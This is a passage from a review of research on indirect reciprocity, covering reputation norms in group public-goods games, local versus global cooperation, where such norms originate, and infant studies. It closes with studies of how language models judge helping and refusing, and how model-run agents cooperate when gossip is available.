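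All 19 groups then played four more rounds of the project. The researchers told ten of the groups that no more helping rounds would follow. Contributions dropped in these groups but held up in the other nine, where students could still expect to need help. The games and the players' records were otherwise the same, so this is good evidence that the students contributed partly to earn later help. However, each group had only six students, and each student could follow everything the others did. In a large society, most people who benefit from a project never find out who contributed to it.

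### One act, many recipients

People could also decide whether to contribute based on the reputations of the others in the group. Ana might join the clean-up only if the people who live along the river deserve it. But some of them probably do and others don't, and the norms described so far cover only how a donor should treat a single recipient.

*Indirect reciprocity in the public goods game with collective reputations* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models people who treat their group as a single recipient. A person considers the rest of the group good if the share of members they think well of reaches some threshold, and then applies one of the leading eight norms. In the simulations, random groups of ten from a population of 60 played a public goods game, and everyone judged privately with a 5 percent error rate.

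People cooperated most when the threshold was moderate. If it was low, they kept contributing to groups full of defectors. If it was high, they refused so often that they could no longer tell defectors from people with good reason to refuse. With a threshold of 90 percent, followers of four of the norms thought well of more than 70 percent of defectors. At moderate thresholds, all of the leading eight norms could sustain some cooperation, whereas only three could when people privately judged one recipient at a time.

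Judging groups makes disagreement less harmful because a single disputed reputation seldom decides how a group is judged. Suppose Ana has a 90 percent chance of thinking well of any given person. She then has a 39 percent chance of thinking well of all nine others in her group, but a 99.9 percent chance of thinking well of most of them.

The same tolerance also protects a single defector. If each contribution of 1 returns 0.9 to every member and a simple majority is enough, everyone else keeps contributing to a group with one defector. The defector earns 8.1 per project, while followers of the norm earn about 7.9 on average. Defectors find it harder to take over such a population, but a few can still do well.

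In *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) excluded such cheats by applying a stricter test. They assumed public assessment and asked which norms resist every other way of acting. They focused on groups of three, where there are 4,096 ways to judge and 64 ways to act. When each kind of error had a probability of 2 percent, 128 combinations were both stable and highly cooperative. The researchers sum up the principle these share as "all good, help; one bad, halt". People contribute if both of the others are good, and a good person who meets exactly one bad person refuses to contribute and stays good.

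The principle is strict because defectors start out rare. Suppose three people can each contribute 1 to a pot that is doubled and split equally. Each gains 1 if all contribute, but a lone defector gains 1.33. A rare defector nearly always meets two good people, so if good people refused only when both of the others were bad, the defector would rarely be punished.

Refusing to cooperate because of one bad member also hurts the innocent third person, and the problem worsens as groups grow. If 2 percent of people have bad reputations, the other members are all good 96 percent of the time in a group of three, 83 percent in a group of ten, and only 14 percent in a group of 100. Wei and colleagues found the same pattern in groups of four, but a city whose residents refused to cooperate whenever one of them had a bad reputation would almost never build anything.

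Some of the 128 norms can also trap a society in a state where almost everyone has a bad reputation. In the strictest of them, a bad person becomes good again only by contributing alongside two good people. If *h* is the share of good people, the chance of meeting two of them is *h*². Suppose that observers wrongly give someone a bad reputation 5 percent of the time and never make the opposite mistake. If good people otherwise keep their reputations, the share settles when

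*h* = 0.95[*h* + (1 − *h*)*h*²].

This holds when *h* is 0, 5.6 percent or 94.4 percent. If more than 5.6 percent of people start out good, the share climbs to 94.4 percent. If fewer do, it falls until nobody is good and nobody contributes. Twelve of the 128 norms have such a tipping point. The tipping point disappears if observers also sometimes mistake bad people for good ones, because the people misjudged this way give others a chance to recover.

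### When local projects compete with global ones

So far each person has belonged to one group with one project. But Ana could give her Saturday to the park on her street or to a river that runs through the whole country, and her neighbours may think better of her if she chooses the park. *Indirect reciprocity undermines indirect reciprocity destabilizing large-scale cooperation* (Schnell and Muthukrishna, 2024) extends Panchanathan and Boyd's model to cover such choices.

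The model divides society into *a* local groups of equal size. Each person can pay 1 towards a global project, 1 towards their local group's project, or nothing. A contribution to the global project becomes *b_g*, which the whole society shares, and a contribution to a local project becomes *b_l*, which only the local group shares. People then exchange favours in random pairs within their local group.

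In one of the researchers' examples, there are five local groups of five people, *b_g* is 3 and *b_l* is 2. The global project is better, because each person gains 2 if everyone contributes to it and only 1 if everyone contributes locally. The table shows what happens as whole local groups switch to their own projects. It leaves out the gains from favours, which are the same in every group.

| Groups that have switched | Gain per person in a group still contributing globally | Gain per person in a group that has switched |
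|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | – |
| 1 | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| 4 | −0.4 | 1.6 |
| 5 | – | 1.0 |

Whatever the other groups do, a group gains 1.4 per person by switching. Its members get back only a fifth of what their contributions to the global project produce, or 0.6 for each unit paid, while the whole 2 from the local project stays in the group. After switching, they still benefit from other groups' global contributions. So every group switches, and everyone ends up with half of what they started with.

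Global cooperation wins only if

*b_g* > *a* × *b_l*.

With five groups and a local benefit of 2, the global benefit would have to be more than 10. A global project that productive would be worth a group's money even if the group considered only its own benefit, so local and global interests would no longer conflict. The condition becomes harder to meet as a society splits into more groups.

Reputation makes the switch harder to begin but doesn't prevent it, because people who switch exchange favours only with neighbours who have also switched. If only a few people in a group switch projects, they lose the favours of neighbours who reward global contributors. With these numbers, and with favours worth 3 that take 1 from the giver and fail 5 percent of the time, about 58 percent of a local group must switch together before they benefit.

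Reputation also still stops people from contributing nothing, because a local group that gave up both its contributions and its favours would save 1 per person and lose 2.5. This requires donors to consider both whether someone contributed and whether they helped others, as does the reply to Fowler's objection. The society in the example is full of people with good reputations who work hard for the wrong project. Panchanathan and Boyd's condition already allowed this, since it does not depend on *B*.

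Schnell and Muthukrishna use the model to explain corruption and nepotism. An official who gives a contract to a cousin cheats the public but behaves well by the family's standards, and relatives who think well of the official can return the favour. The researchers warn that a society with some corruption risks becoming one where people cooperate only within their own small groups. Applying the model to corruption is an interpretation, since the model has no officials, courts or elections.

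### Meeting people from other groups

Much depends on the assumption that favours stay within the local group. A year earlier, in *The evolution of universal cooperation*, Gross, Méder and colleagues (2023) studied a similar choice between projects but varied how often people met members of another group. Their model has two groups of four. Some people, the universalists, contribute to a project that benefits everyone and help other universalists. Others, the parochialists, contribute to their own group's project and help only fellow parochialists in that group.

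Suppose one group consists entirely of universalists and the other has one universalist and three parochialists. The table shows how often members of the mixed group meet somebody who will help them.

| | All meetings within the group | Half of meetings with the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Lone universalist | 0% | 50% |
| Parochialist | 67% | 33% |

In a closed group, the universalist gets no help and would do better by switching to the local project. When half of all meetings cross the boundary, the universalist gets more help than the parochialists, so neighbours who copy successful people will start to support the wider project. In the simulations, universal cooperation took over in well-mixed populations once most people were universalists.

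Mixing also has a drawback, because universal cooperation needs more valuable favours than parochial cooperation does. When a favour was worth 2.5 times what it took to give, parochialists could keep free-riders out of closed groups, but free-riders won when the groups mixed. Gross and colleagues suggest that this may be why some groups restrict contact with outsiders.

They then tested the model with 336 people, who played 20 rounds in pairs of four-person groups. A contribution of 1 to the group's own pool became 2, and a contribution to the common pool became 3. Each player could then give up 1 so that another player got 3. In half of the sessions, players met only members of their own group at this stage, and in the other half they were as likely to meet an outsider as an insider.

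| | Only own group | Equally likely to meet an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Contributed to the common pool | 52% | 73% |
| Contributed to their own group's pool | 37% | 20% |

Rewards changed along with contributions. When players met only their own group, they helped contributors to either pool about equally. When they also met outsiders, they gave more help to contributors to the common pool. The closed groups still put more into the common pool than the model predicted. Players who cared more about others' payoffs in a separate test were more likely to contribute to it whichever version they played, so reputation was not the only reason for their choices.

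In *Indirect reciprocity can foster large-scale cooperation* (2024), Gross and colleagues used these results to answer Schnell and Muthukrishna. They argued that people must care about their reputation with outsiders if outsiders can help them. Their players had helped outsiders as much as they helped members of their own group. Outsiders had also most strongly preferred people who contributed to the common pool, which makes sense because they got nothing from the other group's private project.

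In *Reply to Gross et al.* (2024), Schnell and Muthukrishna agreed that global cooperation would be more stable if people dealt with outsiders more often than with their own group. But they pointed out that Gross and colleagues' model also favours parochialists when people mostly meet their own group, which they consider the realistic case because a local group consists of the people one lives, works and socializes with. By their calculation, local cooperation can take over even if only about a quarter of a person's exchanges are with like-minded neighbours.

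Both sides therefore agree that the result depends on how much contact groups have with one another, but they disagree about how much that is. The reply treats the answer as almost a matter of definition, because a local group is a set of people who see a lot of one another. But people who share a local project may not be the ones who do each other favours. Ana may share a park with her neighbours but depend mostly on colleagues and customers from elsewhere, who have no reason to admire her for looking after it.

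### How much contact is enough?

Contact may matter even when people mostly stay among themselves. In *Free mobility across group boundaries promotes intergroup cooperation* (Gross, Götz and colleagues, 2025), 366 participants played in sets of two three-person groups. They could contribute to their own group's pool, which multiplied contributions by 1.5, or to a common pool, which multiplied them by 1.8. They could then reward another player, as in the earlier experiment. Some players could meet only their own group, some could meet only the other group, and some chose whom to meet in every round.

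Players with a choice mostly stuck to their own group, as the researchers expected. They chose to meet an outsider only 37 percent of the time, and 10 of the 120 never did. Contributions to the common pool still rose over the rounds when players had a choice, although the researchers had expected this preference to make players neglect the pool. Contributions fell when players could meet only their own group.

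Meetings with outsiders, though a minority, seem to have made the difference. In these meetings, players strongly favoured outsiders who had contributed to the common pool. Many said they wanted to encourage the other group to cooperate more widely. In simulations based on the players' decisions, someone who always contributed to the common pool earned 0.3 points more per round in rewards than someone who always contributed to their own group's pool.

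A rough calculation shows why global cooperation did so much better in the experiments than in Schnell and Muthukrishna's example. Suppose everyone contributes globally and a share *q* of each person's exchanges of favours is with outsiders, who help only global contributors. If a whole local group switches to its own project, each member gains *b_l* − *b_g*/*a* from the projects but loses the exchanges with outsiders, which are worth *q* times the net value of a favour. Switching leaves members worse off if the loss is larger than the gain.

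| | Gain from switching | Net value of an exchange | Contact needed | Actual contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schnell and Muthukrishna's example, five groups | 1.4 | 1.9 | 74% | none |
| Gross and colleagues, 2023, mixed meetings | 0.5 | 2.0 | 25% | 50% |
| Gross and colleagues, 2025, free choice | 0.6 | 2.0 | 30% | 37% |

The calculation is too simple, since real players sometimes helped people who had contributed only to their own group. But it suggests that both experiments tested easy cases, because with only two groups, half of the benefit of a global contribution goes to the contributor's own group. If Schnell and Muthukrishna's society had 25 local groups, 99 percent of favours would have to cross group boundaries. Less contact between groups is needed when favours are more valuable. In their five-group example, it would fall from 74 to 37 percent if a favour were worth 5 instead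 of 3.

Neither the experiments nor the model show whether reputation sustains cooperation in a country of millions. In the 2023 simulations, universal cooperation also became rarer as the researchers divided a population of 128 into more groups, but it became more common as the groups grew larger. In the 2025 experiment, participants could meet an outsider with one click, whereas distance, language and travel restrictions can keep people apart in everyday life.

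### Do people care what outsiders think?

Contact between groups helps only if people expect outsiders to reward them and care what outsiders think of them. Tateishi and Imada review the theory of group-bounded indirect reciprocity, which suggests they may not. According to this theory, people assume by default that members of their own group belong to one system of reciprocity, and don't extend the assumption to outsiders. It predicts that people favour their own group both because they expect more cooperation from fellow members and because they worry more about what fellow members think of them.

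The evidence consistently supports the first prediction but is mixed on the second. In one experiment, a picture of watching eyes made people more generous to their own group but not to outsiders. Several other experiments found that concern for reputation increases cooperation with both groups about equally. People also expect outsiders to gossip as readily as fellow members do about how they treat their own group. So people seem to care about their reputation among outsiders but expect less help from them, which reduces the reward for contributing to a wider project.

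Favouritism towards one's own group is widespread. Gross and colleagues cite research that found it in trust and cooperation across 17 societies. In experiments, it appears even when groups are based on something trivial, such as preferring Klee to Kandinsky. But this bias need not prevent outsiders from rewarding good conduct. Semmann, Krambeck and Milinski (2005) concluded that reputation is valuable both within and outside one's own social group.

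How a person treats outsiders can also become part of their reputation. Another study that Gross and colleagues cite found that such reputations can prevent cooperative networks from splitting along political lines. In the river example, Ana's neighbours could admire her for helping people downstream whom none of them will ever meet. They would then be rewarding a global contribution with local favours, an arrangement that Schnell and Muthukrishna's model shows to be vulnerable. It would end if the neighbours agreed to value the park more.

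When people know nothing about an outsider, they may fall back on the reputation of the outsider's group. In Wei and colleagues' 2025 model, new groups form for every project, so a bad group image soon disappears. The researchers note that stereotypes could make a group's image much harder to change where membership is fixed. One person's good deeds hardly affect what others think of a whole district, so Chidi could then do little to improve his district's image, and he would have less reason to behave well towards strangers who had already judged him by it.

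Reputation may also create the groups themselves. Gross and De Dreu (2019), in *The rise and fall of cooperation through reputation and group polarization*, modelled people who follow simple rules, such as treating their friends' friends as friends and their friends' enemies as enemies. These people formed their own groups and cooperated within them, and cooperation rose and fell as the groups formed and broke apart. Stern Judging has a similar effect when people judge privately, as when a single mistake permanently divided Ana and Ben from Chidi. More contact between groups might therefore not be enough to produce cooperation across a society, because people who judge by such rules can divide a population that started undivided.

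## Where do the rules for judging come from?

Most models of indirect reciprocity assume that everyone already judges by the same rule, and are used to test whether cooperation can last. They don't explain how people came to share the rule. García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, point out that a test of stability identifies the states a population would not leave, but not how it would reach them. How it gets there matters because a population in which everyone refuses to help is also stable, whatever rule people judge by.

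### Why it is hard to start

Suppose a few discriminators live among defectors. When Chidi helps Ben, he gives up 1 and improves his reputation, but a good reputation brings him help only if the next donor he meets is also a discriminator. If *f* is the share of discriminators in the town, they do better than defectors only if

*f*(1 − 2μ)*b* > *c*.

Under Image Scoring, Shunning, Simple Standing and Stern Judging, a few discriminators cannot spread among defectors. They must first make up a large enough share of the population, and Kessinger, Tarnita and Plotkin (2022) derive this threshold in *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment*. With a benefit of 3, a cost of 1 and 5 percent errors, discriminators must make up more than 37 percent of the population. If the benefit were ten times the cost, 11 percent would be enough.

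The threshold is lower under Standing, which is L1 of the leading eight. The table uses the same numbers and applies to a town where people share their opinions.

| Rule for judging | Defectors who look good when nobody helps | Followers needed to beat defectors |
|---|---|---|
| Image Scoring | 5% | 37% |
| Simple Standing, Stern Judging | 50% | 37% |
| Standing | 19% | 12% |

Image Scoring penalizes discriminators for refusing to help defectors, while Simple Standing and Stern Judging let defectors earn good reputations by refusing to help one another. Standing largely avoids both problems. Still, 12 percent of a town of 50 is six people, and all six would have to adopt the same norm at about the same time.

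### Competition between groups

One way to get past the threshold is to have many communities, some of which happen to start with a good norm and enough people who act on it. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), in *Stern-Judging*, simulated 64 tribes of 64 people. Each tribe had a single third-order assessment rule. Its members could use any of the 16 action rules and tended to copy those who earned more.

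All assessment rules and strategies were random at the start. Now and then tribes came into conflict, and the tribe with the higher average payoff usually won. The loser's assessment rule then shifted towards the winner's, one judgment at a time, and a few of the winners replaced members of the losing tribe. After thousands of generations, Stern Judging became the common norm under each of the several forms of conflict the researchers tested.

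Pacheco and colleagues attribute this to the norm's clarity. In every encounter, one act is good and the other is bad, so a single bad act ruins a reputation and a single good one restores it. But their model suits a strict norm, because only one act in a thousand leads to a wrong judgment and the whole tribe always agrees on the result. They leave open how the members of a tribe come to share a rule, though they suppose that people learn it through education.

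In a model by Kessinger and colleagues, people adopt a norm by joining a group that uses it. The population has two groups, and the members of each share one assessment rule and one opinion of everybody. Everyone interacts with people from both groups, and people tend to move to the group whose members earn more. If both groups use the same rule, the larger one usually takes over, because its members hold the same opinions as more of the people they meet and so waste less help on people who will refuse to help them.

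When the rules differ, a group that follows Stern Judging can win even if it starts out smaller. The next table shows why, for two groups of equal size with a 2 percent error rate. Each gain covers one turn as donor and one as recipient, with a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1.

| | Stern Judging group | Simple Standing group |
|---|---|---|
| Own members they consider good | 96% | 96% |
| Outsiders they consider good | 75% | 83% |
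| Average gain | 1.79 | 1.64 |

Followers of Stern Judging win because they get help from 83 percent of the outsiders they ask but help only 75 percent of the outsiders who ask them. Once everyone has joined them, the town is no better off than it would have been under Simple Standing, because the two rules produce the same level of cooperation when a whole town shares its opinions.

Stern Judging and Simple Standing both displace Image Scoring, however few people follow them at first. If help is worth ten times its cost, they also displace Shunning, even when 80 percent of the town starts out following it. Stern Judging does even better when people deal mostly with their own group. But when people who share a rule form their own opinions of others, Stern Judging again does badly, and Simple Standing does better than the other three rules.

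Unlike the model with tribes, this one assumes that everyone is already a discriminator. It explains how one norm could replace another, but not how discriminators became common.

### When thousands of norms compete

Murase and Hilbe (2024), in *Computational evolution of social norms in well-mixed and group-structured populations*, let each person carry their own norm. They included all 2,080 distinct third-order norms, so defectors, unconditional helpers and many odder types could appear at any time. Everyone in a population of 50 saw every act but judged it privately. They used a supercomputer to run about 550 million simulations, each of a million donation games, to work out which norms could replace which.

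In a single mixed population, people helped less than 20 percent of the time. When only second-order norms could compete, people hardly helped at all. Standing, Consistent Standing and Staying can each displace defectors, but unconditional helpers then spread by chance, either directly or after other norms have taken over, and allow defectors to return. Simple Standing can be stable once established, but it is rare because it appears only after another cooperative norm has displaced the defectors.

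Murase and Hilbe then divided the population into many groups of 50. People played only within their own group and mostly copied its members, but occasionally copied someone from another group. Most groups defected at first, but more and more of them switched to Standing or a close variant, until nearly everyone helped under a wide range of conditions.

A few groups of defectors always remained, and they prevented unconditional helpers from taking over the whole population, as happens when there is only one group. The result therefore depends on many groups, and also on third-order norms, because cooperation mostly stayed below 50 percent with only second-order norms.

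These models disagree about the winner.

| Setting | Who shares an opinion of each person | Norm that prevails |
|---|---|---|
| Tribes in conflict | the whole tribe | Stern Judging |
| Two groups in one town | each group | Stern Judging |
| One mixed population | nobody has to | mostly defection |
| Many separate groups | nobody has to | Standing |

Murase and Hilbe attribute the disagreement to differences in how much people agree about each other's reputations. Stern Judging requires public assessment, which gossip provides within a group, whereas Standing also works when people judge on their own. This explanation fits the results Kessinger and colleagues got when they switched to private assessment, though the winner in their model was Simple Standing. Their comparison covered only second-order norms, so it did not include Standing.

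Which result applies to people depends on how much they talk to each other before they judge. Adults in the rating experiments mostly approved of helping a bad person, which supports Standing. But a norm can win these contests even if people didn't start with it, and the way people judge today may have developed under conditions that no longer exist.

Yamamoto and colleagues took the gradual rule that people used in their rating experiment and traced how it led to cooperation. All eight strategies were equally common at the start. Defectors spread first by exploiting the strategies that help people with bad reputations. When those strategies had nearly died out, defectors stopped getting help, because under this rule only helping raises a reputation.

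A strategy of helping only people with neutral reputations then took over. Its followers granted about a third of requests. People who helped only those with good reputations did equally well and gradually replaced them. Then people who helped both good and neutral recipients took over. So a population can go through a long period of defection and still reach cooperation, by way of strategies that would look pointless once cooperation is established. The simulation doesn't explain where the rule for judging comes from, because everyone uses it from the start.

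### Learning and changing conditions

In all of these models, successful behaviour spreads because people copy it. But people also learn from their own experience. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) models learners who keep a running estimate of the payoff from helping and from refusing. They usually choose the act with the higher estimate and occasionally try the other.

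How much the learners care about the future is measured by γ, a number between 0 and 1. A benefit that arrives one round later counts for γ times as much as one that arrives now. Helping costs *c* today and brings *b* in the next round, so it pays if γ*b* is greater than *c*, that is, if

γ > *c*/*b*.

Geng and colleagues prove that learners can sustain each of the leading eight if they know one another's reputations and give enough weight to future benefits. With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, a benefit in the next round must count for more than a third of an immediate one. In the simulations, learners who began by refusing to help anyone could reach each of the eight.

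Under Image Scoring, when learners know a recipient's reputation only with probability *q*, the condition becomes γ*q* > *c*/*b*. This is Nowak and Sigmund's condition, *q* > *c*/*b*, with γ added to account for impatience. If *c*/*b* is one third and learners know half of all reputations, γ has to exceed two thirds. However, these learners always refused bad recipients and could only choose how to treat good ones. They therefore could not choose to help everybody, the strategy that undermines Image Scoring in other models.

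The learners discover how to act under a norm that the researchers supply, so the result doesn't explain where the norm comes from. It does suggest that people who grow up in a community with a settled way of judging could learn to cooperate without copying anyone, if they are patient enough.

Hardship might also get cooperation started. *Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models people who depend on a shared resource, such as a fishery, whose state *n* runs from 0 (exhausted) to 1 (abundant). Helping costs the donor *nc*, and refusing costs (1 − *n*)*c*, because selfish behaviour does more harm to everyone, including the selfish, when little is left. The extra cost of helping is then only (2*n* − 1)*c*, and the threshold for discriminators shrinks in proportion.

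| State of the resource | Discriminators needed to beat defectors (*b* = 3, *c* = 1, 5% errors) |
|---|---|
| 1 (abundant) | 37% |
| 0.75 | 19% |
| 0.5 or lower | none |

In the full model, the resource declines when too few people help and recovers when enough do. A town of defectors depletes the resource until helping becomes the better choice, and discriminators spread. By the time the resource has recovered, they are common enough not to be displaced. Jiang and colleagues find that strict norms last in these changing conditions, while lenient ones do well only where the environment is poor and stays poor.

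The mechanism depends on the optimistic assumption that scarcity makes cooperation the sensible choice for each individual. Real shortages can also tempt people to grab what is left. If they do, the threshold rises just when the town most needs it to fall.

### What infants prefer

Children may have some of what norms are built from before anyone teaches them to judge. In 2007 Hamlin and colleagues reported that infants who could not yet talk preferred helpers to hinderers. After watching one character help a climber up a hill and another get in the way, the infants tended to reach for the helper.

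Attempts to repeat the finding have had mixed results. In *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (2020), Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone followed detailed advice from Hamlin, but 16 of their 32 infants reached for the helper, the number expected by chance. Lucca and colleagues then organised a much larger replication with hundreds of infants in dozens of laboratories. Their paper, *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, presents evidence against the preference in the hill scene and concludes that the effect is weaker than researchers had thought, absent, or slower to develop.

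The hill scene may be a poor test. In *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026) showed infants puppets who either returned a lost ball to its owner or took it away. The infants looked longer at the one who returned it. Woo and colleagues add that meta-analyses which include failed replications still find an overall preference for helpful characters. But looking is a weaker sign of approval than reaching, and the largest single study found no such preference. The fairest reading is probably that infants have a small preference for helpers that appears in some scenes and not others.

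The infants also had trouble with mixed records. When a puppet acted one way four times and the opposite way once, infants showed at best inconsistent signs of preferring the more helpful puppet, and they showed none when the single opposite act came first. Reputations in daily life nearly always rest on mixed records, so even if infants do prefer helpers, they would still have much to learn about judging others.

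It would also not settle how to judge someone who helps or refuses to help a bad person, and the successful norms differ on this. Murase and Hilbe mention experiments in which infants seem to judge help for bad characters differently from adults, who mostly approve of it. If this finding holds up, people may start with something closer to Stern Judging and grow more lenient.

### Differences between societies

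The ethnographic review of 153 cultures found that societies judge people differently, which is evidence against the idea that people are born with a complete norm. Competition between groups is one possible explanation for the differences. In Kessinger and colleagues' model, the outcome usually depends on how many people follow each norm at the start, so two societies with the same incentives could settle on different norms because of their histories.

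The existing evidence is not yet enough to test this explanation. Societies can admire different deeds, such as brave or pious ones, and still agree that refusing to help a cheat is excusable. Experiments on how people judge such refusals come from few countries and used different methods, so we can learn little about how the societies differ by comparing the results.

### Language models as judges

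People now ask chatbots for advice on social and moral questions, so the language models behind them could influence the norms people use. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models 43,200 short descriptions of someone helping or refusing to help, and asked whether that person was good or bad. Nearly all the models approved of helping good people and disapproved of refusing them. Most also approved of helping bad people but differed on refusing them, which put them between Image Scoring and Simple Standing. Newer versions tended to be closer to Simple Standing. In simulations where everybody shared one opinion and help was worth five times what the helper gave up, cooperation reached about 51 percent under Image Scoring, 75 percent under Simple Standing and 96 percent under Stern Judging. Only Meta's Llama 3.3 70B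 judged much like Stern Judging, and its norm produced almost no cooperation when people held private opinions. When the researchers told the models to maximize cooperation, the models moved towards Image Scoring, which is worse than Simple Standing when opinions are public but copes better with disagreement. Newer models have since replaced all of these and may judge differently.

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, set up donation games among agents run by eight different language models and told them to pursue their own long-term interest. No two agents met twice. Without gossip, agents run by six of the models never helped, and those run by the other two helped 8 and 36 percent of the time. When recipients could message everyone about how the donor had behaved, helping rose to between 60 and 100 percent. Cooperation fell sharply when the researchers replaced the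 messages with a bare 1 or 0 and did not say which meant good, so the agents needed a shared understanding of the signal as well as a record of who had helped. They could get that understanding from ordinary words, because the models had learned from text written by people who already praise helpers and criticise those who refuse. A population without such a language would have to work out what counts as praise before gossip could increase cooperation.
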